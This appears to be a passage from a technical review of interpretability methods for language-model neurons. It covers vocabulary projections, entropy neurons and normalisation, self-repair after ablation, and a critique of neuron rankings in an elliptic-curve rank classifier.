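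Miller and Neo list several reasons a high projection could fail to predict a token. Attention heads or a group of weaker neurons may produce the same token, the neuron may also raise competing tokens, or later layers may cancel its output. They also had trouble with a few strange tokens that appeared near the top of many neurons' lists. One neuron in the last layer had very high projections onto a group of them.

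A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), found the neuron with the highest projection for every token in GPT-2 Large. These neurons were mostly in the late layers, so the study took the top 40 in each of the last five layers and looked for the attention heads that activate them. One head activates an "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". GPT-4 then wrote a description of when each head was active and used it to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The mean score was 0.575, where 0.5 is chance, so clear examples like the "as" neuron are not typical.

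### Dot product or cosine

A commenter raised the rescaling argument and asked Miller and Neo why they had used the raw dot product instead of the cosine. They replied that cosine could mislead, because if two neurons point exactly towards " an" and one has a write vector 100 times as long, that neuron will have 100 times the effect on the logit. When the commenter explained the argument in full, Miller and Neo accepted that the input weights matter too, and suggested multiplying the projection by the average squared input weight. A further reply added that weight decay should push a neuron's input and output weights towards equal length, and that GELU makes the rescaling inexact in GPT-2.

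The 100-fold example works only if both neurons have the same activation, an assumption the commenter had questioned. The point about GELU is correct but makes little difference for strongly active neurons, because GELU(z) is almost exactly z when z is large. At an activation of 10, halving neuron 892's input weights and bias and doubling its write vector would change its contribution by less than one part in a million.

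Weight decay is the better argument for the dot product. If it keeps the lengths of a neuron's input weights and write vector roughly equal, a long write vector comes with large input weights, which tend to produce large activations, so length indicates strength. Cosine ignores length, so the dot product is better for finding influential neurons in GPT-2, though it is still a substitute for the direct contribution, which includes the actual activation. The proposed correction goes too far. In a ReLU network, rescaling by c divides the projection by c and multiplies the squared length of the input weights by c², so the score still changes by a factor of c. Using the length instead of its square would cancel this factor.

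None of this affects the result for neuron 892, because patching measures the neuron's effect directly. It does affect the search for other neurons, because both leads in the second search tend to grow with the length of the write vector, so the search favours neurons with long write vectors.

### Several meanings in one write vector

The " though" neuron failed because the search expected one token per neuron. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use a measure that allows for several. They multiply a weight vector by the unembedding matrix to get one number z_t for each token t, and compute the kurtosis of these numbers,

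Kurt(z) = E[((z_t − μ)/σ)⁴] − 3,

where μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of zero. High kurtosis means that the neuron acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest. For example, a neuron that raised four of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by the same amount and left the others alone would have a kurtosis of about 12,600. Dividing by σ makes the measure independent of the vector's length, so the dispute over dot product and cosine does not arise.

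Avrahamy and colleagues take high kurtosis as a sign that a neuron has a single coherent meaning. As evidence, they compare random neurons with "concept vectors", neurons that earlier work had linked to specific concepts. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B. This is partly expected because concept vectors have clear patterns in their vocabulary projections. Ablating the concept vectors impairs the model's knowledge of the concepts, which is stronger evidence for them. A neuron with kurtosis near zero is harder to interpret. It may mix several meanings, or it may do something that has little to do with particular tokens, such as adjusting the model's confidence. Avrahamy and colleagues place functions of this kind outside the scope of their method.

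For neurons that mix meanings, they propose a method called ROTATE. It starts from a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a vector v of the same length, obtained by reflecting w, that minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where z is now the vocabulary projection of v. The first term rewards directions that act on few tokens, and the second keeps v close to w. The method then masks the tokens that v affects most and searches again, 50 times in all. Without the masking, nearly every search returns the same direction. The resulting vectors are called vocabulary channels. It takes about 6.7 hours on one H100 GPU to process a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but the method needs no text.

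One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B shows why a single projection can mislead in a gated MLP. When its activation is positive, which happens on technical text about signs and negation, it promotes words like "negative" and "positive". When its activation is negative, as in "it wasn't until 1817", it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". Its write vector has separate channels for these two groups of words.

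In one of two causal checks on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a neuron's gate vector, one of its two sets of input weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on inputs they had matched to that channel and stayed almost unchanged on others. Part of the fall follows from the method, since they matched each input to the channel it aligned with most, but the lack of change on other inputs is informative. A separate test of the channel descriptions had mixed results. A language model wrote sentences to fit each description, and these activated the neuron significantly more than neutral sentences for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer. The best method based on SAE features reached 34% to 49%.

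In the second check, a scaled-up write vector replaced a token's embedding in a prompt that asks the model to repeat words. Removing a channel cut the share of that channel's words in the output by 87% to 90% on average, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24%. This shows that the model can read the meanings separately. But the vector passes through the whole network, whereas the neuron's real output passes only through the layers above it. Miller and Neo's patching is more direct evidence of how a neuron affects a prediction, but it covers only one neuron.

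The whole vector also doesn't necessarily promote a channel's words. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up each channel's top tokens in the projection of the original vector. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle of the list. They take this as evidence that ROTATE does more than reorder the tokens that a plain projection already ranks highest. If channels of write vectors behave the same way, the neuron has almost no direct effect on many of the words that describe its channels, because all its output channels act together whenever it fires. The projection of the whole write vector is still the right quantity for ranking neurons by their direct effect on a given answer.

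## Confidence neurons: large effects with almost no projection

Some neurons in the last layer of a language model have almost no projection onto any output direction, yet ablating them changes how confident the model is in its next token. They act by changing the size of the residual vector, which the model divides by just before unembedding. The earlier formulas treated this size as a constant. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary.

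### Large weights that the unembedding ignores

The search for these neurons began with weight size. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so a neuron that keeps them probably lowers the loss by enough to outweigh the penalty. In a replication of GPT-2 Medium, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that most neurons with very large weights fire on the token that marks the start of a text. An exception was neuron 945 in the last layer, which had the 15th largest weight norm of the model's 98,304 neurons but the lowest variance of all in its effects on the logits. It added nearly the same amount to almost every logit, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

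The researchers fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values and compared the effects with those of 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the divisor and raised the entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. A neuron in the previous layer, whose write vector has a cosine of −0.886 with the first neuron's, had the opposite effect. But fixing an activation doesn't show how the model uses the neuron on ordinary text. In some cases, a higher activation also lowered the entropy instead of raising it.

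Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these neurons at their natural activations and worked out where their write vectors point. They looked in the last layer for neurons with a long write vector and a low value of

LogitVar(w_n) = Var_t[(u_t·w_n) / (‖u_t‖ ‖w_n‖)],

where u_t is the unembedding column for token t and the variance is over the vocabulary. This is the variance of the write vector's cosine with each token. If it is close to zero, the neuron has a small projection, relative to its length, for almost any pair of words one might compare.

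Stolfo and colleagues then used a singular value decomposition to split GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix into 768 orthogonal directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix passes each one on to the logits. The strength drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the last dozen or so directions, which they call an effective null space. A random write vector would have only about an eighth of its length there, since √(12/768) = 0.125.

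It isn't clear why training leaves these directions nearly unused. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, a training method that sets random entries to zero. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had lower singular values than an otherwise identical version trained without it, especially among the smallest ten. This is only one comparison on a small model, and models trained without dropout could still have entropy neurons.

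### Ablation with the normalisation held fixed

If these neurons act through the final normalisation, holding its divisor fixed should remove most of their effect. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its mean, let the divisor change, and measured the average absolute change in the model's loss. They then repeated the ablation with the divisor held at its original value. No layers follow these neurons, so any difference between the two results comes from the normalisation.

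They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random ones, on 25,600 tokens of web text. Fixing the divisor did not significantly change the effect of the random neurons, but it made the effect of the entropy neurons much smaller, for some only a small fraction of the total effect.

GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B have similar neurons, but the strength of the result varies. Holding the normalisation divisor fixed removes about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so most of the effect in those two families is direct. These percentages are only loosely shares of the total, because they compare averages of absolute values. The direct and normalisation effects don't add up to the total if they have opposite signs on some tokens.

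On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378, makes the model's predictions less confident. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its mean, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where the model had been confident and wrong.

The effect was largest on repeated text, where GPT-2 is very confident because it can copy what came before. When a passage of 100 tokens appeared twice in a row, limiting the neuron's activation during the second copy to its mean from the first lowered the entropy by up to 70%. For naturally occurring repeats of six tokens, the reduction was up to 20%. The neuron's measured importance therefore depends heavily on which texts the researcher uses for the ablation.

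Entropy neurons' activations also changed more than those of any other last-layer neurons when text began to repeat. So they would probably score well on decodability for the label "this text is a repeat", but there is no reason to expect the same for a label such as singular or plural.

### The normalisation term in the gradient

The mechanism is easiest to derive for RMS normalisation, which Llama uses. It divides the final residual vector x by its root mean square, ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If we absorb the learned scaling weights into u and ignore the small constant that prevents division by zero, the metric is

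m = √d (u·x)/‖x‖.

As the activation of a last-layer neuron rises, the dot product u·x grows at the rate u·w_n, and the length ‖x‖ grows at the rate (x·w_n)/‖x‖. The quotient rule gives

∂m/∂a_n = √d (u·w_n)/‖x‖ − m (x·w_n)/‖x‖².

This is still the write vector's dot product with ∂m/∂x, as in the general identity, but the divisor is no longer held fixed. The first term is the direct projection, rescaled by the divisor. The second is m times the relative growth of the residual vector per unit of activation. This second term does not contain u·w_n, so it is nonzero even when the projection is zero, provided that m and x·w_n are both nonzero.

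A two-dimensional example shows the size of the term. Let x = (3, 4), u = (1, 0) and w_n = (0, 1). The length of x is 5, so m = √2 × 3/5 = 0.849. The projection is zero, and the derivative is −0.849 × 4/25 = −0.136. If we raise the activation by 1, x becomes (3, 5), its length becomes √34, and m falls to 0.728. The change is −0.121, slightly smaller in magnitude than the −0.136 given by the gradient, because each further unit of length lowers m by less.

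Ferrando and colleagues describe normalisation geometrically, in a way that makes this less surprising. The rescaling puts every residual vector on a sphere of radius √d. Because this fixes the vector's length, the more of it lies in directions that the unembedding doesn't use, the less remains in the directions that it uses.

A neuron that writes only into the null space changes the divisor, which multiplies every logit by the same factor, the old length divided by the new one. In the example, this factor is 5/√34, or 0.857, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1.17. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the distribution becomes flatter.

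The formula may also explain why a higher activation sometimes lowered the entropy. Let r be the residual vector without this neuron's contribution. Then

‖x‖² = ‖r‖² + 2a_n(r·w_n) + a_n²‖w_n‖².

If r·w_n is negative, raising a_n from zero first shortens the vector and makes the model more confident. The vector starts to lengthen only after a_n passes −(r·w_n)/‖w_n‖². The partner neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction, so it could make r·w_n negative whenever it is active. If r·w_n is zero, the gradient at a_n = 0 is also zero, even though a large positive or negative activation would lengthen the vector.

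Removing a model's normalisation offers a further test, since its entropy neurons should then lose their main route to the output. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, GPT-2's form of normalisation, which also subtracts the mean. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three entropy neurons changed the entropy far more than the loss. With the three neurons ablated, the models with and without LayerNorm had about the same entropy, roughly 2.785, but their losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%. Losing these neurons therefore accounts for the difference in entropy, but not for all of the overconfidence the paper found in models without LayerNorm.

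### Which rankings would include them

Neither Stolfo and colleagues nor *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* ranked these neurons by gradient, so the implications for gradient rankings are inferred. A method that treats the normalisation divisor as a constant in the backward pass, as RelP does, keeps only the first term of the derivative. It would give a last-layer neuron with no projection a score of zero, however much the neuron changes the output.

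Researchers who want to divide the logit difference among the components that produced it have a good reason to freeze the divisor. Multiplying x by any positive number leaves m unchanged, so if we multiply each part of x by its full gradient, the results always add up to zero. In the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate gets 0.543 and the second −0.543. With the divisor frozen, they get 0.849 and 0, which add up to m. However, researchers will not find entropy neurons with the frozen version.

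The second inference is that even a full gradient or an exact ablation ranks these neurons high only for some metrics. Suppose "are" and "is" both have a logit of 3 and 20 other tokens have a logit of 0. A null-space neuron that lengthens the residual vector by 10% divides every logit by 1.1. The logit difference between "are" and "is" stays at zero, but the probability of "are" falls from 0.334 to 0.302 and the entropy rises from 2.09 to 2.27 nats.

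A large logit difference reverses this. If the logit for "are" is 8 higher than the logit for "is" and all other tokens have negligible probability, the same neuron lowers the logit difference by 0.73 but the probability of "are" by less than 0.0004. Using a logit difference, as is commonly advised, makes these neurons' scores proportional to the logit difference itself, so it hides them only when that difference is small.

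Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which affect confidence without relying on the divisor. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. They have projections, but would barely change the logit difference between two equally common words. The sign of the projection can also be misleading. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens, yet it brings the model's output closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often relative to their frequency.

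*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that setting entropy neurons to their mean activation made models switch between information in the prompt and facts learned in training more often than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons did. Rescaling alone has trouble explaining this, because multiplying all the logits by one positive number cannot change the answer if a model always outputs its top token. Either the selected neurons also have some direct effect, perhaps enough to decide between two close candidates, or the switch depends on how the answers were sampled.

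Entropy neurons might also explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and chose the ten with the lowest LogitVar. These neurons were largely the same in the base and post-trained models and had similar weights, so the paper concludes that they cannot explain the difference. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the comparison covers only output weights, and post-training could have changed how strongly the same neurons fire.

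### Large projections with small total effects

The opposite error is to rank a component high for a projection that has little effect on the final output. One cause is erasure, in which a later component reads what an earlier one wrote and writes its negative, which cancels the contribution in normal operation. The other is self-repair, which happens only after an ablation and makes the total effect understate the component's normal role. Most of the measurements are of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, rather than MLP neurons.

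Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in a four-layer model. One head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads remove about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from the values these six heads read, 91% of the vector remained after that attention block, compared with 12% normally. This shows that the later heads were responding to the vector itself, rather than writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

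The erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens. The first head also seemed to favour "bottom" over "top" at the end of a sentence about a cupboard, but its apparent contribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues gave it unrelated text as input. The head had the right projection for that answer without using anything in the sentence. This was one head in one small model, and the researchers chose the prompts to expose the problem.

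Self-repair is common in a much larger model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention and MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

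Some of the compensation came from later attention layers that increased their contribution, and some from late MLPs. These MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs, and the compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed. McGrath and colleagues had trained the model without dropout, so training with randomly missing parts can't explain the compensation.

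Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test on single attention heads with general text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose when the head was removed.

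Part of this repair comes from the same division that entropy neurons use. With S and S′ for the divisor before and after the ablation, z for the original logit and ΔD for the change in direct effect, their formula is

Δz = (S/S′ − 1)z + (S/S′)ΔD.

A null-space neuron has a ΔD of zero, which leaves only the first term. For a head, both terms matter. Its output usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter and all the remaining logits larger. If z is 15, ΔD is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the drop.

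Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Pythia-160M and measured the normalisation divisor on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% with mean ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide because the ratios were so noisy that they had to cap each one between 0 and 100%.

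In these experiments, MLP neurons mainly compensate for ablated attention heads. When one head in Llama-7B was ablated, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the most responsive neuron usually had a negative direct effect on the correct token, and ablating the head made that effect less negative. The neurons that compensated varied by prompt, and none was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

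None of the three studies ablated single MLP neurons to measure how well the rest of the network compensates, so the figures of 30%, 61% and 70% may not apply to single neurons. The formula for the divisor does apply, since it holds for anything that writes to the residual stream. For a last-layer neuron, only normalisation can cause repair. For neurons in earlier layers, later layers can also erase or replace the neuron's output, and how often this happens has to be measured.

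Rushing and Nanda expect incomplete self-repair to do limited harm to a search for important components, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out when only a fraction of their effect is measured. To reduce the distortion, they suggest either freezing LayerNorm during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing LayerNorm makes sense for a head whose removal happens to shorten the residual vector, but it would hide most of what an entropy neuron does. Stolfo and colleagues ran each ablation with and without LayerNorm frozen, which avoids having to choose in advance.

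## An elliptic-curve classifier: decodable neurons against heavily weighted ones

When only a linear readout follows a neuron, its projection and gradient are the same number, so only decodability can give a different ranking. Pranav Konda studied a model close to this case in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*. Konda ranked the 512 neurons of a small classifier's last MLP by Fisher score and by projection, and the neurons with the largest projections were far from the top of the Fisher list. Konda infers from this that the model's readout is sub-optimal. The paper's other results suggest instead that projection size is a poor guide to what the readout uses.

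### Telling two kinds of curve apart

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions with rational coordinates, while a curve of higher rank has infinitely many (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Konda's model classifies curves as rank 0 or rank 1.

The classifier's input comes from counting an equation's solutions modulo primes. If the equation has N_p solutions modulo p, including one "at infinity", the Frobenius trace is t_p = p + 1 − N_p. For all but a few primes, the trace lies between −2√p and 2√p, so dividing by 2√p gives a number between −1 and 1. Traces are also defined for composite numbers. The model receives the first 128 traces, but the 31 at primes determine all the others.

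Curves with infinitely many rational solutions tend to have more solutions modulo p and therefore lower traces. The Mestre-Nagao sum uses this to estimate the rank:

S = (1/log B) Σ_{p<B} (log p / p) t_p.

As B grows, S should approach 1/2 for rank 0 and −1/2 for rank 1. Used alone as a predictor, S has an AUROC of about 0.95.

Konda trained 50 copies of the model on four-fifths of a set of 62,298 curves and held back the rest for testing. The copies averaged 98.7% accuracy on rank 0 curves and 99.5% on rank 1 curves. The training set contains a related curve with identical traces for 60% of the test curves, but the model chosen for close analysis still reached 98.9% accuracy on the test curves without one.

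Other small networks do equally well. *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao Sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for Elliptic Curves* (Bieri, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.81% for a convolutional network that sees 1,229 traces per curve. In the tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026), which calls the task nearly saturated, even a plain fully connected network reaches 99.13% on a smaller set of curves. We should therefore expect many neurons to carry the answer and, because they are redundant, some to have small projections.

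### What follows the last MLP

The model has two layers, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 ReLU neurons per MLP. It predicts from an extra token placed before the traces. The output metric m is the rank-0 logit minus the rank-1 logit, so a positive projection w_n·u favours rank 0. In absolute terms, the last MLP contributes on average 3.2 times as much to m as the first, so Konda concentrates on the last MLP's neurons.

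It isn't clear whether a normalisation step comes between this MLP and the classifier. The paper mentions no final normalisation and writes m as a plain dot product with the final vector. It describes the model as "pre-norm", meaning that each block normalises its input, but that doesn't settle the question, because PyTorch's transformer encoder makes the final normalisation optional.

If the model has a final normalisation, the gradient would include an extra term from its divisor, the term that matters for entropy neurons. Leaving the normalisation's learned scaling weights out of u could also change the order of the projections. Normalisation is unlikely to explain the whole mismatch, but it's easy to check for in the code.

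### Two lists of neurons

Konda measured how well the top k neurons in each list separate the two ranks, fitting a logistic probe to the k activations for the Fisher list and adding up the direct contributions a_n(w_n·u) for the list ranked by absolute projection. The second method uses the model's own weights and needs no fitting.

At k = 20, the probe has an AUROC of 0.992 and the sum of contributions has 0.956. The gap is much larger for short lists. With one to five neurons, the sum of contributions stays at chance, between 0.501 and 0.507. The sixth neuron, N199, raises it to 0.883. The two curves converge only at k = 200. All ten neurons with the largest projections are outside the Fisher top 100.

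Given that last result, the top of one list looks unrelated to the top of the other, rather than opposed to it. If the two rankings were unrelated, we would expect only about two of the ten to be in the top 100 of 512, and there would be an 11% chance of finding none.

N199 is one of these ten neurons, so at least 100 others have a higher Fisher score. If the five neurons ahead of it barely vary, the sum of all six ranks the curves in nearly the same order as N199 alone, and N199 must have an AUROC of about 0.88 by itself. A neuron that informative would miss the top 100 only if the layer held a lot of redundant information. Konda does not report how well a probe on 20 random neurons performs, and in BERT random units performed nearly as well as the best ones.

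### Inside the Fisher top 20

Konda treats the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores as the circuit that computes rank. Seventeen of them fire more on rank-0 curves, and the other three fire more on rank-1 curves. A weighted sum of the prime traces predicts each neuron's input to the ReLU with an R² of 0.81 to 0.89.

The most discriminating neuron, N99, has weights in this sum that resemble the Mestre-Nagao weights, log p / p (Spearman correlation 0.997, Pearson 0.952). Its input is mostly positive for rank-0 curves and negative for rank-1 curves, so the ReLU usually outputs zero for rank 1. Two more of the top five rank-0 detectors match the order of the Mestre-Nagao weights equally well, but the other two have Spearman correlations of only 0.59 and 0.65.

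These correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they look. Over the same 31 primes, the simpler weights 1/√p have a Spearman correlation of 0.9996 with log p / p and a Pearson correlation of about 0.97. Both are higher than N99's correlations. N99 clearly computes a sum that gives small primes more weight, but other smoothly decreasing formulas might fit it equally well.

Bieri and colleagues found a similar decline in their convolutional network when they took the derivative of each class score with respect to each input trace. Late in training, these gradients fell as p increased, much as the Mestre-Nagao weights do. Multiplying gradient by input reconstructed the score well in the first three epochs, but over training as a whole the median error ranged from about 30% to 100% of the score change being reconstructed. The average gradients therefore describe what the trained network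 is sensitive to but do not give a formula for its output.

The projections of the 20 neurons are harder to explain. For 14 of them, the sign matches the firing pattern, so a neuron that fires on rank-0 curves raises the rank-0 logit. For the other six, it does not. Three fire mainly on rank-0 curves but push the output towards rank 1, with projections from −0.24 to −0.27, and all three rank-1 detectors push it towards rank 0, with projections of about 0.2.

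The 20 contributions sum to an average of 9.71 on rank-0 curves and 1.19 on rank-1 curves. Konda concludes that the model signals rank 1 by the absence of a push towards rank 0. This can't be the whole mechanism, because the model predicts rank 1 only when m is negative, and the circuit's average contribution is positive for both classes. On a typical rank-1 curve, the biases, earlier layers and other 492 neurons must together contribute less than −1.19. Konda doesn't say which of these account for the negative contribution.

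### Is the readout sub-optimal?

The complete model has an AUROC of at least 0.999 on each of the three groups of test curves that Konda examined. It therefore misorders at most one in 1,000 random pairs of a rank-0 and a rank-1 curve, compared with eight for the 20-neuron probe and 44 for the 20 largest projections. The model's readout thus outperforms the probe that is supposed to reveal its weakness. The readout has the advantage of using every neuron, but a fair test of whether its weights are sub-optimal would also use every neuron.

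The comparison at k = 20 also changes two things at once. The abstract says that the readout weights extract only 0.956 "from the same neurons", but the method section selects a different set of neurons for each score. The results agree with the method section. N99 separates the classes well by itself, and multiplying its activation by any nonzero weight would leave that separation intact, so a list that began with the best Fisher neurons could not start at chance. Konda therefore reports only two of the four combinations needed:

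| Neurons | Fitted probe | Model's own weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 20 by Fisher score | 0.992 | Not reported |
| Top 20 by absolute projection | Not reported | 0.956 |

If the top-right value were close to 0.992, the model's weights would be nearly as good as the probe's on the same neurons, and the gap would come from the choice of neurons. If the bottom-left value were close to 0.992, the neurons with large projections would hold nearly as much information as the others, and the gap would come from fitting.

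Ranking by absolute projection also ignores how much each neuron varies. Let s_n² be the average of a neuron's variances in the two classes. Its contribution to the average gap in m between the classes then has the size

|(μ_0 − μ_1)(w_n·u)| = F_n s_n |w_n·u|.

The Fisher list uses the first factor and the projection list uses the third, but neither uses the second, s_n. A neuron with a projection of 1 that varies by 0.01 moves m much less than one with a projection of 0.2 that varies by 2. The projection list also depends partly on the arbitrary scale of each ReLU neuron.

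### Useful weights on uninformative neurons

Even an optimal readout can give its largest weight to an input that carries no information about the answer. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The first has a mean of 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other. The second has a mean of zero in both, but its noise is correlated with the first channel's. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because adding it cancels much of the noise.

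Adding these channels one at a time in order of weight gives a curve like Konda's. The second channel has the larger weight, so the curve starts at that channel's AUROC of 0.5. With the covariances in the example, adding the first channel raises the AUROC to 0.9995, compared with 0.98 for the first channel alone. A partial sum can therefore start at chance and then jump even when the weights are optimal.

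*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls an input like the second channel a suppressor. It notes that the gradient of a linear model is just its weights, so ranking inputs by gradient also marks a suppressor as important. That ranking correctly reflects what the classifier uses, because the classifier would do worse without the second channel, and is wrong only if read as showing where the class information is.

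The same effect can reverse the sign of a neuron's weight. Suppose two neurons have equal variance and a noise correlation of 0.8, and their class means differ by 3 and 1 in the same direction. The best weights are in the ratio 2.2 to −1.4. The second neuron fires more on the first class but gets a negative weight, because it is more useful for removing noise from the first neuron than for the class information it carries.

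Some of Konda's six mismatched neurons may work this way. The three that fire on rank 0 all correlate best with the trace at 19, and the three that fire on rank 1 with the trace at 43, so each group might correct for other neurons that give its trace too much weight. This is only a guess. When Konda reversed the signs of the six projections, the AUROC of the summed contributions hardly changed at any k, so these signs matter little, whether they are mistakes or corrections.

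The five neurons with the largest projections could also be suppressors, or they could act like biases by firing about equally on every curve. Some could instead fire on only a few difficult curves. Such a neuron would have a low Fisher score and an AUROC near 0.5, but it could still correct some of the remaining errors. With accuracy near 99%, a few of these neurons could make a noticeable difference.

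### The missing ablations

In the only neuron ablation the paper reports, removing N405, a rank-1 detector with a projection of 0.19, lowered m by an average of 0.026 on the curves where it fires. This confirms that the neuron pushes the output towards rank 0, but it adds little else, because without a final normalisation, removing a neuron must lower m by exactly that neuron's direct contribution.

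Konda did run broader interventions on input positions, patching the residual stream at each one and averaging over 200 pairs of curves. The trace at 31 had the largest effect, although it received almost no attention in the head that the paper uses for comparison. The trace at 11 received the most attention there but was not among the ten positions with the largest effects. Attention is a convenient score, but in this head it did not identify the input with the largest effect, which makes the lack of similar tests for neurons more noticeable.

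Those tests would take very little compute. Replacing a last-layer neuron's activation with its mean ā_n changes m by (ā_n − a_n)(w_n·u). One pass over the test curves records everything needed to ablate any neuron or group of neurons. If the model has a final normalisation, one also has to recompute that step and the classifier.

It would be better to rank neurons first by their signed contribution to the class gap, (μ_0 − μ_1)(w_n·u). These contributions add up to 9.71 − 1.19 = 8.52 for the 20 circuit neurons. Konda doesn't give the total for all 512 neurons, so we can't tell how much of the layer's class separation comes from the circuit. This ranking would still miss suppressors, since their class means don't differ.

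To find those, one could set each of the ten neurons with the largest projections to its mean activation and measure the model's AUROC and accuracy, then do the same for the Fisher top 20 and for random groups of each size. The comparison should cover all 50 models, since the neuron analysis covers only one, which Konda chose because its predictions were the most typical. The models agree on 99.2% of test curves on average, but they could make the same predictions using different neurons.

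The claim about the readout needs a separate test that compares the model's own weights with a probe fitted to all 512 activations, using held-out curves. The probe could improve the AUROC by at most 0.001. If ablating the ten neurons with the largest projections had no effect, Konda would be right to call the top five inconsequential. But large weights on neurons that hardly vary would not make the readout less accurate.

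## Grammar and factual errors: neurons that predict a label against neurons the model uses

Konda ablated only one of the decodable neurons in the elliptic-curve classifier, so we can't tell how much that model depends on the rest. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) had already tested whether the units that best encode a grammatical attribute, such as tense or gender, are the ones a language model uses. They used several methods to rank units by how well they encode the attribute, then tested each ranking by training a probe on the top units and by changing those units inside the model. The ranking that usually did worst with a probe was the most effective for changing the output.

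Their units are the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a word after a given layer, not MLP neurons. Later layers read these coordinates directly, so a coordinate has no write vector, but one can measure its decodability and intervene on it as with a neuron. Most of the experiments used multilingual BERT (M-BERT), and the rest used XLM-R and a few single-language models.

### Three rankings and two probes

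The first ranking orders all 768 units by their average absolute weight in a linear probe trained on all of them. The second uses a probe that assumes normally distributed activations, starting with the unit that classifies best and repeatedly adding whichever unit helps most. The third, called Probeless, requires no training. For an attribute with two values, it scores each unit by the absolute difference between its class means, |μ_0 − μ_1|, which is the numerator of the Fisher score. For an attribute with more values, it adds up the differences over all pairs.

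Earlier work judged a ranking by training a probe on its top k units, usually the same kind of probe that produced the ranking. The accuracy depends on both the probe and the ranking, so a strong probe can do well on badly chosen units. To separate the two effects, Antverg and Belinkov paired the linear and Gaussian probes with all three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random order. They did this for 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, covering nine languages and 13 attributes.

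In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate on random units, or even on the units ranked worst, than the linear probe was on its own top-ranked units. Sometimes the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one.

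Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label, which carries no grammatical information, and measured how well the probes learned these labels. Beyond a certain number of units, the gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on random labels was always larger for the linear probe than for the Gaussian probe.

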